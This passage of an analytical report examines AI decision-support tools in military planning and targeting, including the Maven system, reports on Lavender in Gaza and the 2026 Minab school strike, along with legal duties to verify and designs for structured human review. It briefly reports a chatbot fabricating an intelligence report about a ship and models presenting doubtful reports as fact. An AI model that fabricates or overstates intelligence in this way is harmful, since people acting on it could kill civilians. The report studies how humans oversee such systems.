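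The models also tended to present doubtful reports as facts. When a scenario made it possible to make a listed mistake about what was known, they made it 44% of the time. A staff that starts from such a brief may base every later plan on an unconfirmed report.

The 62% does not show that models are worse than people, because no human staff wrote briefs for comparison. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that a planning team takes a week or more to write a brief, so a rough draft in minutes could be valuable. Human judges of plans are also not very consistent. Four trained planners who graded 190 items split two against two on 26 of them. This inconsistency is another reason to find out who judged the DASH plans.

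#### People and models in crisis games

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) is an early comparison of language models with experts, and the models it tested are now outdated. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and gave OpenAI's models the same decisions. The broad pattern of choices was similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on the model and how the researchers used it. When the models simulated a discussion between players, the simulated players agreed with one another far too easily. Describing these players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

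Newer models may behave differently, so a headquarters should repeat such tests on the model it uses. If the fault persists, a simulated staff debate will be a poor substitute for one among officers who disagree.

People may also respond to advice differently in a crisis than in a tactical exercise. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) cites a 2024 simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders hesitated over AI recommendations and slowed down to question them. If a tool saves a staff 18 minutes, the commander could spend that time questioning its recommendations.

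### Why more options may not mean a better decision

A feasible plan can still fail because the enemy reacts to it. A test of COA-GPT, which was built on GPT-4 Turbo and a version of GPT-4 that could read images, missed this risk. The software planned an attack across a river in an adapted version of the computer game StarCraft II, where the enemy moved to set defensive positions and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert, and the COA-GPT versions lost more friendly units than the other methods. The expert could give new orders throughout the battle, while the software gave orders only at the start, so the scores don't compare planning skill alone. The models are long out of date, but a passive enemy would inflate a newer model's score just as much.

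Suppose the brigade's chance of a successful crossing depends on which bridge the enemy guards.

| Brigade's plan | Enemy guards the north | Enemy guards the south |
|---|---|---|
| Cross in the north | 30% | 80% |
| Cross in the south | 70% | 40% |

The enemy is now in the south. Software that assumes he will stay there ranks the northern crossing first, with an 80% chance of success. If he sees the preparations and moves north, that chance falls to 30%. A commander who secretly chooses north with a probability of three in eight, and south otherwise, has a 55% chance whichever bridge the enemy guards. Ranking the two plans by feasibility would not lead her to this strategy. Game theory is therefore a sensible direction for DASH, though real staffs rarely know the percentages.

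Gallitelli (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that planners may come to trust whatever they can count. His main example is the American use of enemy body counts in Vietnam. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and the counts did not measure the enemy's will to fight. Planning software could come to be judged in a similar way, by the number of options it produces per minute.

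**Shared assumptions** are another weakness. If ten plans each have a 10% chance of failing for unrelated reasons, the commander will almost certainly have one that works. But if all ten assume that the bridges can carry tanks, and there is a 10% chance that they can't, there is a 10% chance that every plan fails. Generating another thousand plans from the same brief would not reduce that risk.

The order of a **ranked list** then determines which plans get attention. In DASH 2, the software ranked weapons for each target and often explained the ranking, which DefenseScoop reports made battle managers more confident. That confidence is helpful only if the ranking is good. Sorting by a single score may also fill the top of the list with near-copies, such as five northern crossings at slightly different hours, and push the only southern crossing off the screen. The releases give the number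 of solutions but not how many were clearly different from one another.

Ohlund expects the machine's role to grow. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he describes the computer making and ranking all the recommendations, after which the human "will then just make some final decisions". The human could reject a bad plan but would have no reason to look for a good one that the computer had ranked 40th. The published DASH results do not report how often operators took the first option. Showing crews the same options in different orders would reveal how much the ranking affects their choices.

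### Don't staffs also settle too early?

Human planners, too, have habits that limit their choices. The crews in DASH 2 produced three plans in 16 minutes, and one sergeant told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of a particular reconnaissance aircraft when he needs to investigate something. A satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He found the software useful because it suggested things he would not have considered. This is one person's account, but the benefit he describes does not depend on the machine being more accurate than he is. A staff that has missed a good option gains from a list that includes it, as long as someone can recognise it.

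Officers may find it hard to recognise a good machine-generated plan. Hill and Blair argue that the best one may look wrong to experienced officers, much as General Sherman thought Grant's successful march on Vicksburg in 1863 was reckless. They also cite AlphaGo, whose strangest move against a champion Go player proved decisive. But Go has fixed rules, and software can play against itself any number of times to test which moves win. A brigade staff can't test its plans this way, and a brilliant plan may look as odd to a tired officer as a bad recommendation, such as using an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

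Hill and Blair propose giving several independently developed AI systems the same problem and trusting the plans on which they agree. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, however. Spiro found that language models from different companies made highly correlated forecasting errors, and systems given the same intelligence will repeat any mistakes in it. Disagreement is more useful. If one system recommends sending the brigade north and another recommends south, the staff can find out which assumption accounts for the difference and send a patrol to check it.

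## What review do the rules require, and what has happened in live targeting?

A recommendation to strike a building normally goes through several checks before anyone fires. People once did all of this work. Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that software now helps identify, select and nominate targets, and that this may leave people with little real say in legally important decisions. Their main example is Israel's reported use of such software in Gaza. The law requires attackers to verify their targets, but it doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend on a machine's recommendation or what evidence he must consult, so much depends on how each headquarters works.

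### From nomination to strike

Suppose software nominates a building as an enemy command post. The building was once a barracks, but a clinic moved in years ago and nobody updated the database. The table shows the typical steps in handling this recommendation. Armed forces name and order the steps differently, and staffs often combine or repeat them.

| Step | Question | How the false label can get through |
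|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Is this building a candidate for attack? | The software takes the label from the database |
| Identification | Is it really a command post? | Analysts use old images, or the same database |
| Protected sites | Is it on the no-strike list? | Nobody has listed the clinic |
| Civilian harm | How many civilians would a strike kill? | Staff count the neighbours and assume that everyone inside is a combatant |
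| Legal advice | Would the attack be lawful? | The lawyer relies on the facts in the file |
| Approval | Should the attack go ahead? | The commander sees that all the earlier checks are complete |
| Last check | Has anything changed? | The crew looks for recent changes, and the mistake is years old |

These steps protect civilians much better if they use different evidence. Suppose five checks each catch half of all false labels. If each check uses its own evidence, about 3% of false labels get past all five. If all five rely on the same database entry, as many as half may get through.

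The time available also varies. Staffs can prepare a fixed target, such as a headquarters, months before a war, but they may have only minutes for a moving missile launcher. Software can speed up both kinds of work, but rushing is much harder to justify when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years.

### The duty to verify

The main legal rule, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions), requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the rule likely to be part of customary law, which binds states whether or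 not they have joined the treaty.

"Feasible" is usually taken to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. A platoon under fire can do less than a headquarters planning an attack for next month. An attacker can therefore meet the duty and still be wrong, so a mistaken strike is not automatically unlawful. When there is doubt, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is not being used for military action.

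Software can make more checks feasible. If a program can compare a thousand targets with a public map in a few minutes, a headquarters will struggle to argue that it had no time for the comparison. But the duty to check falls on people, so a commander cannot meet it by pointing out that the software raised no warning.

Wolf shows that much of the verification happens before an operator sees any recommendation. The first decisions are which classes of people or objects are lawful targets, whether soldiers or software will sort individuals into those classes, and which features count as evidence. The soldiers or software then do the sorting, and the last step is to identify and locate the target. Each of these steps can affect whether civilians end up on the target list.

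Suppose a system scores people from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. With a threshold of 90, the list contains 1,000 people, 50 of them civilians. Lowering the threshold to 80 adds another 1,000 people, 300 of them civilians, which raises the share of civilians on the list from 5% to 17.5%. The officers who review the names did not choose the lower threshold. Wolf accepts that human oversight remains essential, but argues that precautions such as a higher threshold may also be necessary.

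### Rules for weapons and rules for recommendations

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing after the Iran war began, point out that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks plans. They attribute this gap to an assumption that such software leaves human judgement intact because a person still authorises the attack.

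They want the Pentagon to extend the directive so that it makes a named person accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target, requires careful human review at every stage, and requires logs to be kept for later audit. They also want lawyers to review target-generating software as a "means or method of warfare", a category that includes weapons. The named person and the logs would make it much easier to reconstruct how a mistake happened. The demand for careful review is weaker, because a headquarters could formally comply while checking targets against the same outdated database at every stage.

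The defence authorisation law for 2026 also provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework should help the Pentagon find faulty models, but it won't correct a false entry in an intelligence database.

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers military AI generally, so its scope is wider than the directive's. Under it, states should train personnel so that they understand a system's limits and are less prone to automation bias. The United States launched the declaration, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. It isn't legally binding, and it includes no test of whether the training works.

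UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons concern lethal autonomous weapons. A tool that recommends targets to an officer falls outside that category, even if the officer accepts every recommendation. An agreement limited to autonomous weapons could therefore exclude most of the systems now in use.

Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that, under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or turn a local community against the force that depends on it for intelligence. Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Both advisers will need to keep pace as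 the web speeds up target nominations, and the policy adviser's question is harder to reduce to a checklist.

### Gaza: what did the 20 seconds consist of?

Abraham's 2024 report on Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, gives the best-known account of hurried review. According to the report, the system rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a threshold as operatives of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups were not known to have female operatives. A second system, Where's Daddy?, then alerted officers when the target got home. A third, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

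Abraham also reported that the army had checked a sample of Lavender's results and found about 90% to be correct. If so, about one name in ten was wrong, and checking the target's sex could remove only the women among them. If the account is right, what the officers checked was a bigger problem than how long they took, because even 20 minutes spent on that check would not have helped much.

Israel disputes the account. The Israel Defense Forces said in 2024 that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that procedures required a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm. Israel and some legal scholars argue that critics should look at the whole targeting process, not just the software.

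That is a reasonable point, since 20 seconds could be enough for a final look at a file that analysts had spent a day preparing. But it would be almost no review if the score was the only evidence. Israel's description of its procedures also does not show how closely officers followed them in the first weeks of the war. Records of what each officer opened, and for how long, could settle much of this, but neither side has published any.

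Wolf sensibly treats the factual basis of the report as debated and uses Lavender only as an illustration. The officers' testimony is serious evidence that some review was perfunctory, but we cannot tell from it how common this was or how many civilians died because of it.

### Maven's speed

The main argument for the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, is that it saves labour. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University, reports that about 20 people using Maven in exercises matched the output of a targeting cell of about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This compares exercises with a real war, and it measures output rather than how many targets were correctly identified. A smaller cell also has fewer people who might know that a target's use has changed, for example that a barracks is now a clinic.

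In the war with Iran, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to senior US officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it a secure place in the budget. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the United States carried out 13,500 strikes and that Maven supported almost all of them.

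A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. This pace of strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent on review, because planners had probably prepared many of the targets long before. The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, stressed that humans always make the final decision. That may well be true, but his statement doesn't show what those humans checked.

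Critics often cite Maven's accuracy. Pentagon figures from 2024, which Air Force Times repeats, suggest that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as poor weather. The figures are old and measure object recognition in images. They do little to explain the war's most notorious mistake, in which the missiles hit the building that planners had chosen.

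### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Early reports put the toll at about 175, but O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children.

The evidence that the United States struck the school is strong. Two officials told The Intercept that the US military's preliminary investigation had reached that conclusion in March (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school that day. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump initially blamed Iran.

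There is also good evidence of how the school became a target. It stands on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which, as Just Security notes, were a lawful target. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says that satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound, and that images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. By 2018 the school had painted walls and a football pitch, but the US database still listed the site as military. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* reports that Central Command used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

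Much of the rest comes from anonymous officials. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The note never reached the people who planned the strike. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

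The same officials said that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from any of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the site before the launch. We can't know whether a full team would have found the mistake among more than 1,000 targets, but looking for schools and clinics was much closer to its job than to anyone else's.

#### Has anyone shown that AI played a part?

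According to Torpey, staff fed the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some of Maven's users expected it to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, although it is unclear why. Officials involved in the review considered this overreliance one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated images.

If they are right, Minab was partly an error of omission, because the users took the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was sound. The aircraft experiment with West Point cadets did not test for errors of that kind.

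Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data. People familiar with its contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the quality of Maven's input data. This is a fair defence against the charge that Maven misidentified the school. It is a weaker defence of the product's design, because a system that ranks targets by combining old and new records could at least display each record's age.

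In March, several reports played down AI's role. The Washington Post (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and others familiar with the campaign, who said people were responsible. These accounts are compatible with the later ones, because people failed to keep the record up to date and others may then have relied on software to detect the error.

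Officials have confirmed that Maven helped choose targets in Iran, and anonymous officials say it recommended the school as a target. The published evidence does not show that Maven, or the Claude language model reportedly built into it, created the false label. It also does not show that the school would have survived if staff had drawn up the target list by hand from the same database.

Torpey mentions a clearer case of AI error than Minab, where the false information was already in the database. A special operations analyst used a chatbot that fabricated a report that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and US forces nearly boarded the ship.

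#### What have the inquiries established?

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September argued that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were speaking about military AI generally, and their testimony does not establish what happened at Minab.

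The next day, a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in strikes on the school and on a sports facility (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). Torpey quotes the mission's conclusion that, in the school strike, the failure to verify "went beyond mere negligence" and the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

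The claim that the United States knew of the risk is the hardest to assess from outside. If the analyst's note never reached the planners, they may not have known about this school. But The New Arab, citing CNN, reports that officials ignored warnings about old intelligence and that analysts could not update everything before the strikes began. A commander who knows that many of his records are out of date has reason to doubt each of them, even without a warning about a particular building.

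Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The case is strong because the United States chose when to attack. The school was on a public map, and the target was not fleeting, so planners could have delayed the strike on that block. An analysis by Lawfare adds that US forces have often studied the pattern of life around a target before striking. Even a brief look on a school day might have shown children arriving. Surprise has military value in an opening attack, but leaving one block until the second day would probably not have forfeited it.

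The Pentagon could answer many of these questions by publishing its own report. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had not released the report by 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote.

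### Does speed leave approval without scrutiny?

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review intelligence, and that mistakes will follow. The officials in Torpey's account said that work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and that the pace of the first day left less time for additional confirmation.

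Speed matters because an officer needs time to check a second source. But the Minab record had been wrong for about a decade, and another hour with the same file would probably have left the planners just as confident. A quick check of a public map might have stopped the strike.

Slow decisions can go wrong in the same way. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. The military had watched the targeted car for hours and mistaken ordinary errands for preparations for a bombing. A second Lawfare article compares the victims with those at Minab and argues that the underlying problem is the Pentagon's practices, not AI. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, similarly told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged".

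More time is therefore useful if reviewers spend it on evidence that could contradict the recommendation. Otherwise a headquarters can slow down, produce longer files and still make the same mistakes. Lewis also says that AI that simply copies existing tasks can lead to the same kinds of error, only faster. He sees the biggest risk as a failure to check the results of a strike afterwards, because without those checks a military cannot learn whether its tools are making things better or worse.

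### What if every target is lawful?

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany point out that if software finds more lawful targets, an army can cause more destruction without making any errors. Better identification cannot solve this problem. The law prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, but it does not limit the number of attacks that pass this test.

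Suppose a traditional staff finds 100 lawful targets, and a strike on each would kill one civilian on average. A commander reasonably judges each strike to be proportionate. Software then finds another 900 targets that pass the same test. Striking all of them raises the expected number of civilian deaths from 100 to 1,000, even if every reviewer has done the job perfectly.

A defender of the software could reply that a faster campaign may end the war sooner. An army that strikes 100 targets a month still strikes 1,000 in ten months, and civilians endure a much longer war. Better information might also let an army replace a large, crude attack with several small ones. Both are possible, so a longer target list does not necessarily mean more deaths.

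The Iran war gives little support to the first reply. By July, according to O'Connor, Cooper had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein argues that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The war shows that a military can get through an enormous target list without ending the fighting, though one war cannot show what would have happened with fewer strikes.

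If staff strike the most valuable targets first, later ones will tend to offer less military advantage, so the same expected harm to civilians may be proportionate for the tenth target and excessive for the thousandth. A headquarters that sets a single acceptable level of civilian harm for the entire list would overlook this difference.

Reviewers in the targeting sequence examine one building at a time, so none of them has to consider the total harm. Britain's policy adviser comes closest to having that job, since "should we?" can include the effect of yet another strike. But an adviser who sees only individual files will find it hard to judge a campaign. Someone senior needs to compare the running total of expected and actual harm with what the strikes have achieved.

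### Can faster analysis free time for checking?

Militaries have serious reasons to use these systems. People are slow at searching thousands of images and reports, and a tired analyst may miss the one that matters. If software cuts the work on a target from three hours to ten minutes, a commander has 170 more minutes to check the target. He could ask for a new image, call someone who knows the town, or have a second team argue that the target is civilian.

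He could also spend those 170 minutes on 17 more targets. The reports from Iran suggest that the Pentagon mostly chose to strike more targets, since the pace of strikes rose after the teams working to reduce civilian harm had shrunk by about 90%. Feldstein says militaries use targeting systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. The software did not require that choice, and a commander could decide before a campaign begins to reserve part of the saved time for verification.

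Software can do some of the checking too. After Minab, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. The Decoder describes a similar idea, in which software compares military records with services such as Google Maps and refers any discrepancy to a person. This would cost very little compared with a missile, and it could have caught the Minab error.

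Users may rely too much on such checks. Some of Maven's users reportedly relied on a warning function that did not exist, and they may rely even more on a real one. A public map will not show a clinic that opened last week in a cellar. An enemy might also add false schools to the map to protect real headquarters, so a conflict between records should prompt further investigation but not automatically remove the target.

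Summers argues that Western forces cannot keep their present form of human oversight at machine speed, and should redesign it rather than abandon it. He wants allied governments to agree now which judgements must remain human, and to use the same technology to improve oversight. That is a better aim than asking officers to review material faster. But according to Lewis, militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't provide them. Palantir added its new check on the age of database records after the strike on the school, although this was not a new kind of information.

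## How is a structured review designed?

A structured review is a fixed sequence of checks that a person or team must complete before acting on a machine recommendation. The strike on the school in Minab passed the approvals, apparently because none of them compared an old record with newer evidence. A review therefore needs checks that can each catch a particular kind of mistake.

The table sets out eight steps. No published trial appears to have tested the whole sequence, and most of the evidence on individual steps comes from medicine and online experiments.

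| Step | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Tested with military or intelligence staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define what would make the recommendation wrong | The reviewer looks only for support | A few minutes | No |
| Record a first judgement | The machine's answer becomes the starting point | Time, and some stubbornness | Cadets did this, but no group skipped it for comparison |
| Show the recommendation with its data | Nobody notices old or unsuitable data | Software changes and realistic testing | Partly: more detail changed Israeli personnel's willingness to strike, but their accuracy is unknown |
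| Check a source the machine did not use | Reviewer and machine share an error | Scarce drones and analysts | No |
| State an alternative explanation | Nobody considers an innocent use | Time | Yes, without machine advice, and with little benefit |
| Get a second opinion | One person's mistake goes through | A second officer, and more good targets rejected | No |
| Accept, amend, reject or defer, with a reason | Approval is the only easy choice | Delay | No |
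| Keep a record | The same error returns | Storage, and fear of blame | No |

Findings from other fields may not carry over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

### Decide what would make it wrong

Before opening the recommendation, the reviewer lists the facts that would make it a mistake. For a building, these include a change of use since the last image, a wrong address and civilians living upstairs. A unit can write most of the list once for each type of target. The list also helps the reviewer notice what is missing from the file.

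In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for office writing tasks. Some contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. People who looked for assumptions judged the work more accurately than those who answered what-if questions, and accepted faulty work less often. But no group did clearly better than the control group, and doing both did not help.

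An adjusted analysis in the same study reverses this ranking. It also reverses which tasks were hard and which were easy, so it may contain a coding error. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, which suggests that a headquarters should not choose its checks based on which ones officers like.

### Record an answer before seeing the machine's

An independent first judgement is an answer that the reviewer records before seeing the machine's. An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how strongly seeing an answer can influence experts. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and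 from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

The best-known trial of ways to prevent this is also dated, because it used a simulated AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online workers to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals. The AI was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

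| Condition | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Answer first, wait or click | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Slowing people down recovered less than half of the accuracy they had lost to wrong suggestions. A 19-point improvement on a quarter of the questions should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points, but overall accuracy rose by only about one point, presumably because people also rejected more correct suggestions. The three delaying designs did not differ significantly, so the trial is better evidence for interrupting people in some way than for having them answer first. People tended to dislike the designs that best protected them from wrong suggestions.

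Later studies show that recording an answer first doesn't fully protect reviewers from wrong machine advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. No participants saw the feedback first, so the study cannot show how much worse the results would have been in that order.

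People can also become stubborn once they have given a first answer. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) reports that pathologists mostly refused advice that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the advice was correct. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations more when these matched their own view. It is therefore risky to let the first reviewer alone settle a disagreement with the machine. The disagreement is a good reason to gather new evidence or ask someone else.

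The case for having the reviewer answer before she sees the machine's answer is strongest when a formula will combine the two, because pooling forecasts helps less when the forecasters have seen each other's figures. To assess a target this way, she needs the raw images without the software's label. Even then, she knows that the software flagged the building. A unit could prevent this by adding buildings that the software did not flag. If these made up a fifth of her queue, her workload would grow by a quarter.

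### Show the evidence before the verdict

The reviewer next sees the recommendation, the data behind it, the age of the data, and the software's error rate in testing. The order in which she sees them probably matters.

In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online raters to check facts in AI-written sentences. They varied how much of a fact-checking assistant's work the raters could see, and focused on 280 sentences where the assistant was unsure. Raters who saw only the assistant's search results and quotations were right 79% of the time when the assistant was right, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When the assistant was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters (64% against 62%).

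Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy to as much as 86% when the assistant was right, but left them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score had a similar drawback. A reviewer can check a quotation against its source, but an explanation mostly gives her arguments for the machine's answer.

The best display also changed as people gained experience. In a later round, after the raters had improved at the task, the quotations no longer helped, and the full display with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than they were when working alone. A targeting cell would need to repeat such a test as its officers gain experience.

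How the software phrases its output can also matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in mental health crises. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When it only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. A targeting display could likewise show "six covered lorries, image from March 2024" before it shows "weapons store".

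The tested error rate is easy to misread because the share of flags that are right also depends on how common the targets are. Suppose software detects 90% of weapons stores and wrongly flags 10% of other warehouses. If half the warehouses in its test are weapons stores, 90% of its flags are right. In a city where 50 of 1,000 warehouses hold weapons, the software flags 45 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950, so only 32% of its flags are right. The display should therefore show the share of correct flags in conditions like the present ones, or a note that nobody has measured it.

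*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) proposes hiding the software's confidence until the analyst has recorded a judgement. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, offers this as an opinion and reports no trial, but Jain and colleagues' results support it. He also warns that software may filter out other targets before a commander sees them. Displaying the one remaining target better would not solve that, so he wants doctrine to specify when software must show alternatives.

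### Use a source the machine did not use

The reviewer needs a source that could be right when the machine is wrong, such as a new image, a public map or someone who knows the town. Looking again at an old image cannot show what has changed since it was taken. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists were slightly more accurate when they had information that the AI lacked, but no comparable trial seems to exist for targeting.

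Separate documents may share a source. Five intelligence reports, for example, may all repeat a label that came from one image. The reviewer has to trace each report back to what someone saw or heard, and confirm that the software did not use the same evidence. This takes analysts' time, and getting a new image may mean diverting a drone from other work.

### State another explanation

Intelligence agencies have long tried to stop analysts settling on one explanation too early. According to *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, a 2004 US law required structured techniques to prevent this. In one of the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, then favours the explanation with the fewest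 inconsistencies.

Trials of the analysis of competing hypotheses have found little benefit. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, recount that the trained analysts were no more accurate than the others and reasoned less consistently. But 80% of the untrained group put the evidence into a table like the technique's, so the trial mainly tested the training and the scoring rule. The 2024 paper also describes a trial with 191 law students, in which the technique did not change how likely they thought a suspect was to be guilty. Only about a third of those who had learned the technique used its table.

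The 2024 study tested the layout on 161 university students and staff. Confirmation bias, defined here as relying only on supporting evidence, was less common when the explanations were listed down the side, while the standard layout did not reduce it. Changing the layout is easy, but nobody has yet shown that it helps analysts. In a second experiment, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias to begin with, so the technique may address a problem that many of them do not have.

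Giving people alternatives may not be enough either. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes experiments in which people acting as expert witnesses favoured the side that had hired them. Giving them three alternative scenarios did not reduce the bias. A more demanding review would ask the reviewer to name one specific innocent explanation and an observation that would distinguish it from the machine's explanation. This would probably work better because it can lead to new evidence, but it still needs a trial.

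#### Would a debate between machines help?

A review can also get an alternative by having two AI systems argue opposite sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, which might be the wrong one, accuracy barely changed (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

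The rise is encouraging, but the judges started below the 50% that guessing would achieve. The researchers had deliberately included many people with false beliefs about the topic. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and in a group that size, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate in their fact-checking study, and it neither helped nor harmed their raters.

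Debate is better suited to exposing weak reasoning than to discovering missing facts, so the search for a new source should come first. A targeting review could use two programs to argue for and against the claim that a warehouse holds weapons. If both programs have only the same old image, the debate cannot reveal that the building now stores flour.

### Keep the second reviewer independent

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of the machine's errors. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But if the second misses 80% of the errors the first missed, both miss 24% (0.3 × 0.8), so adding the second reviewer catches only six more errors in every hundred.

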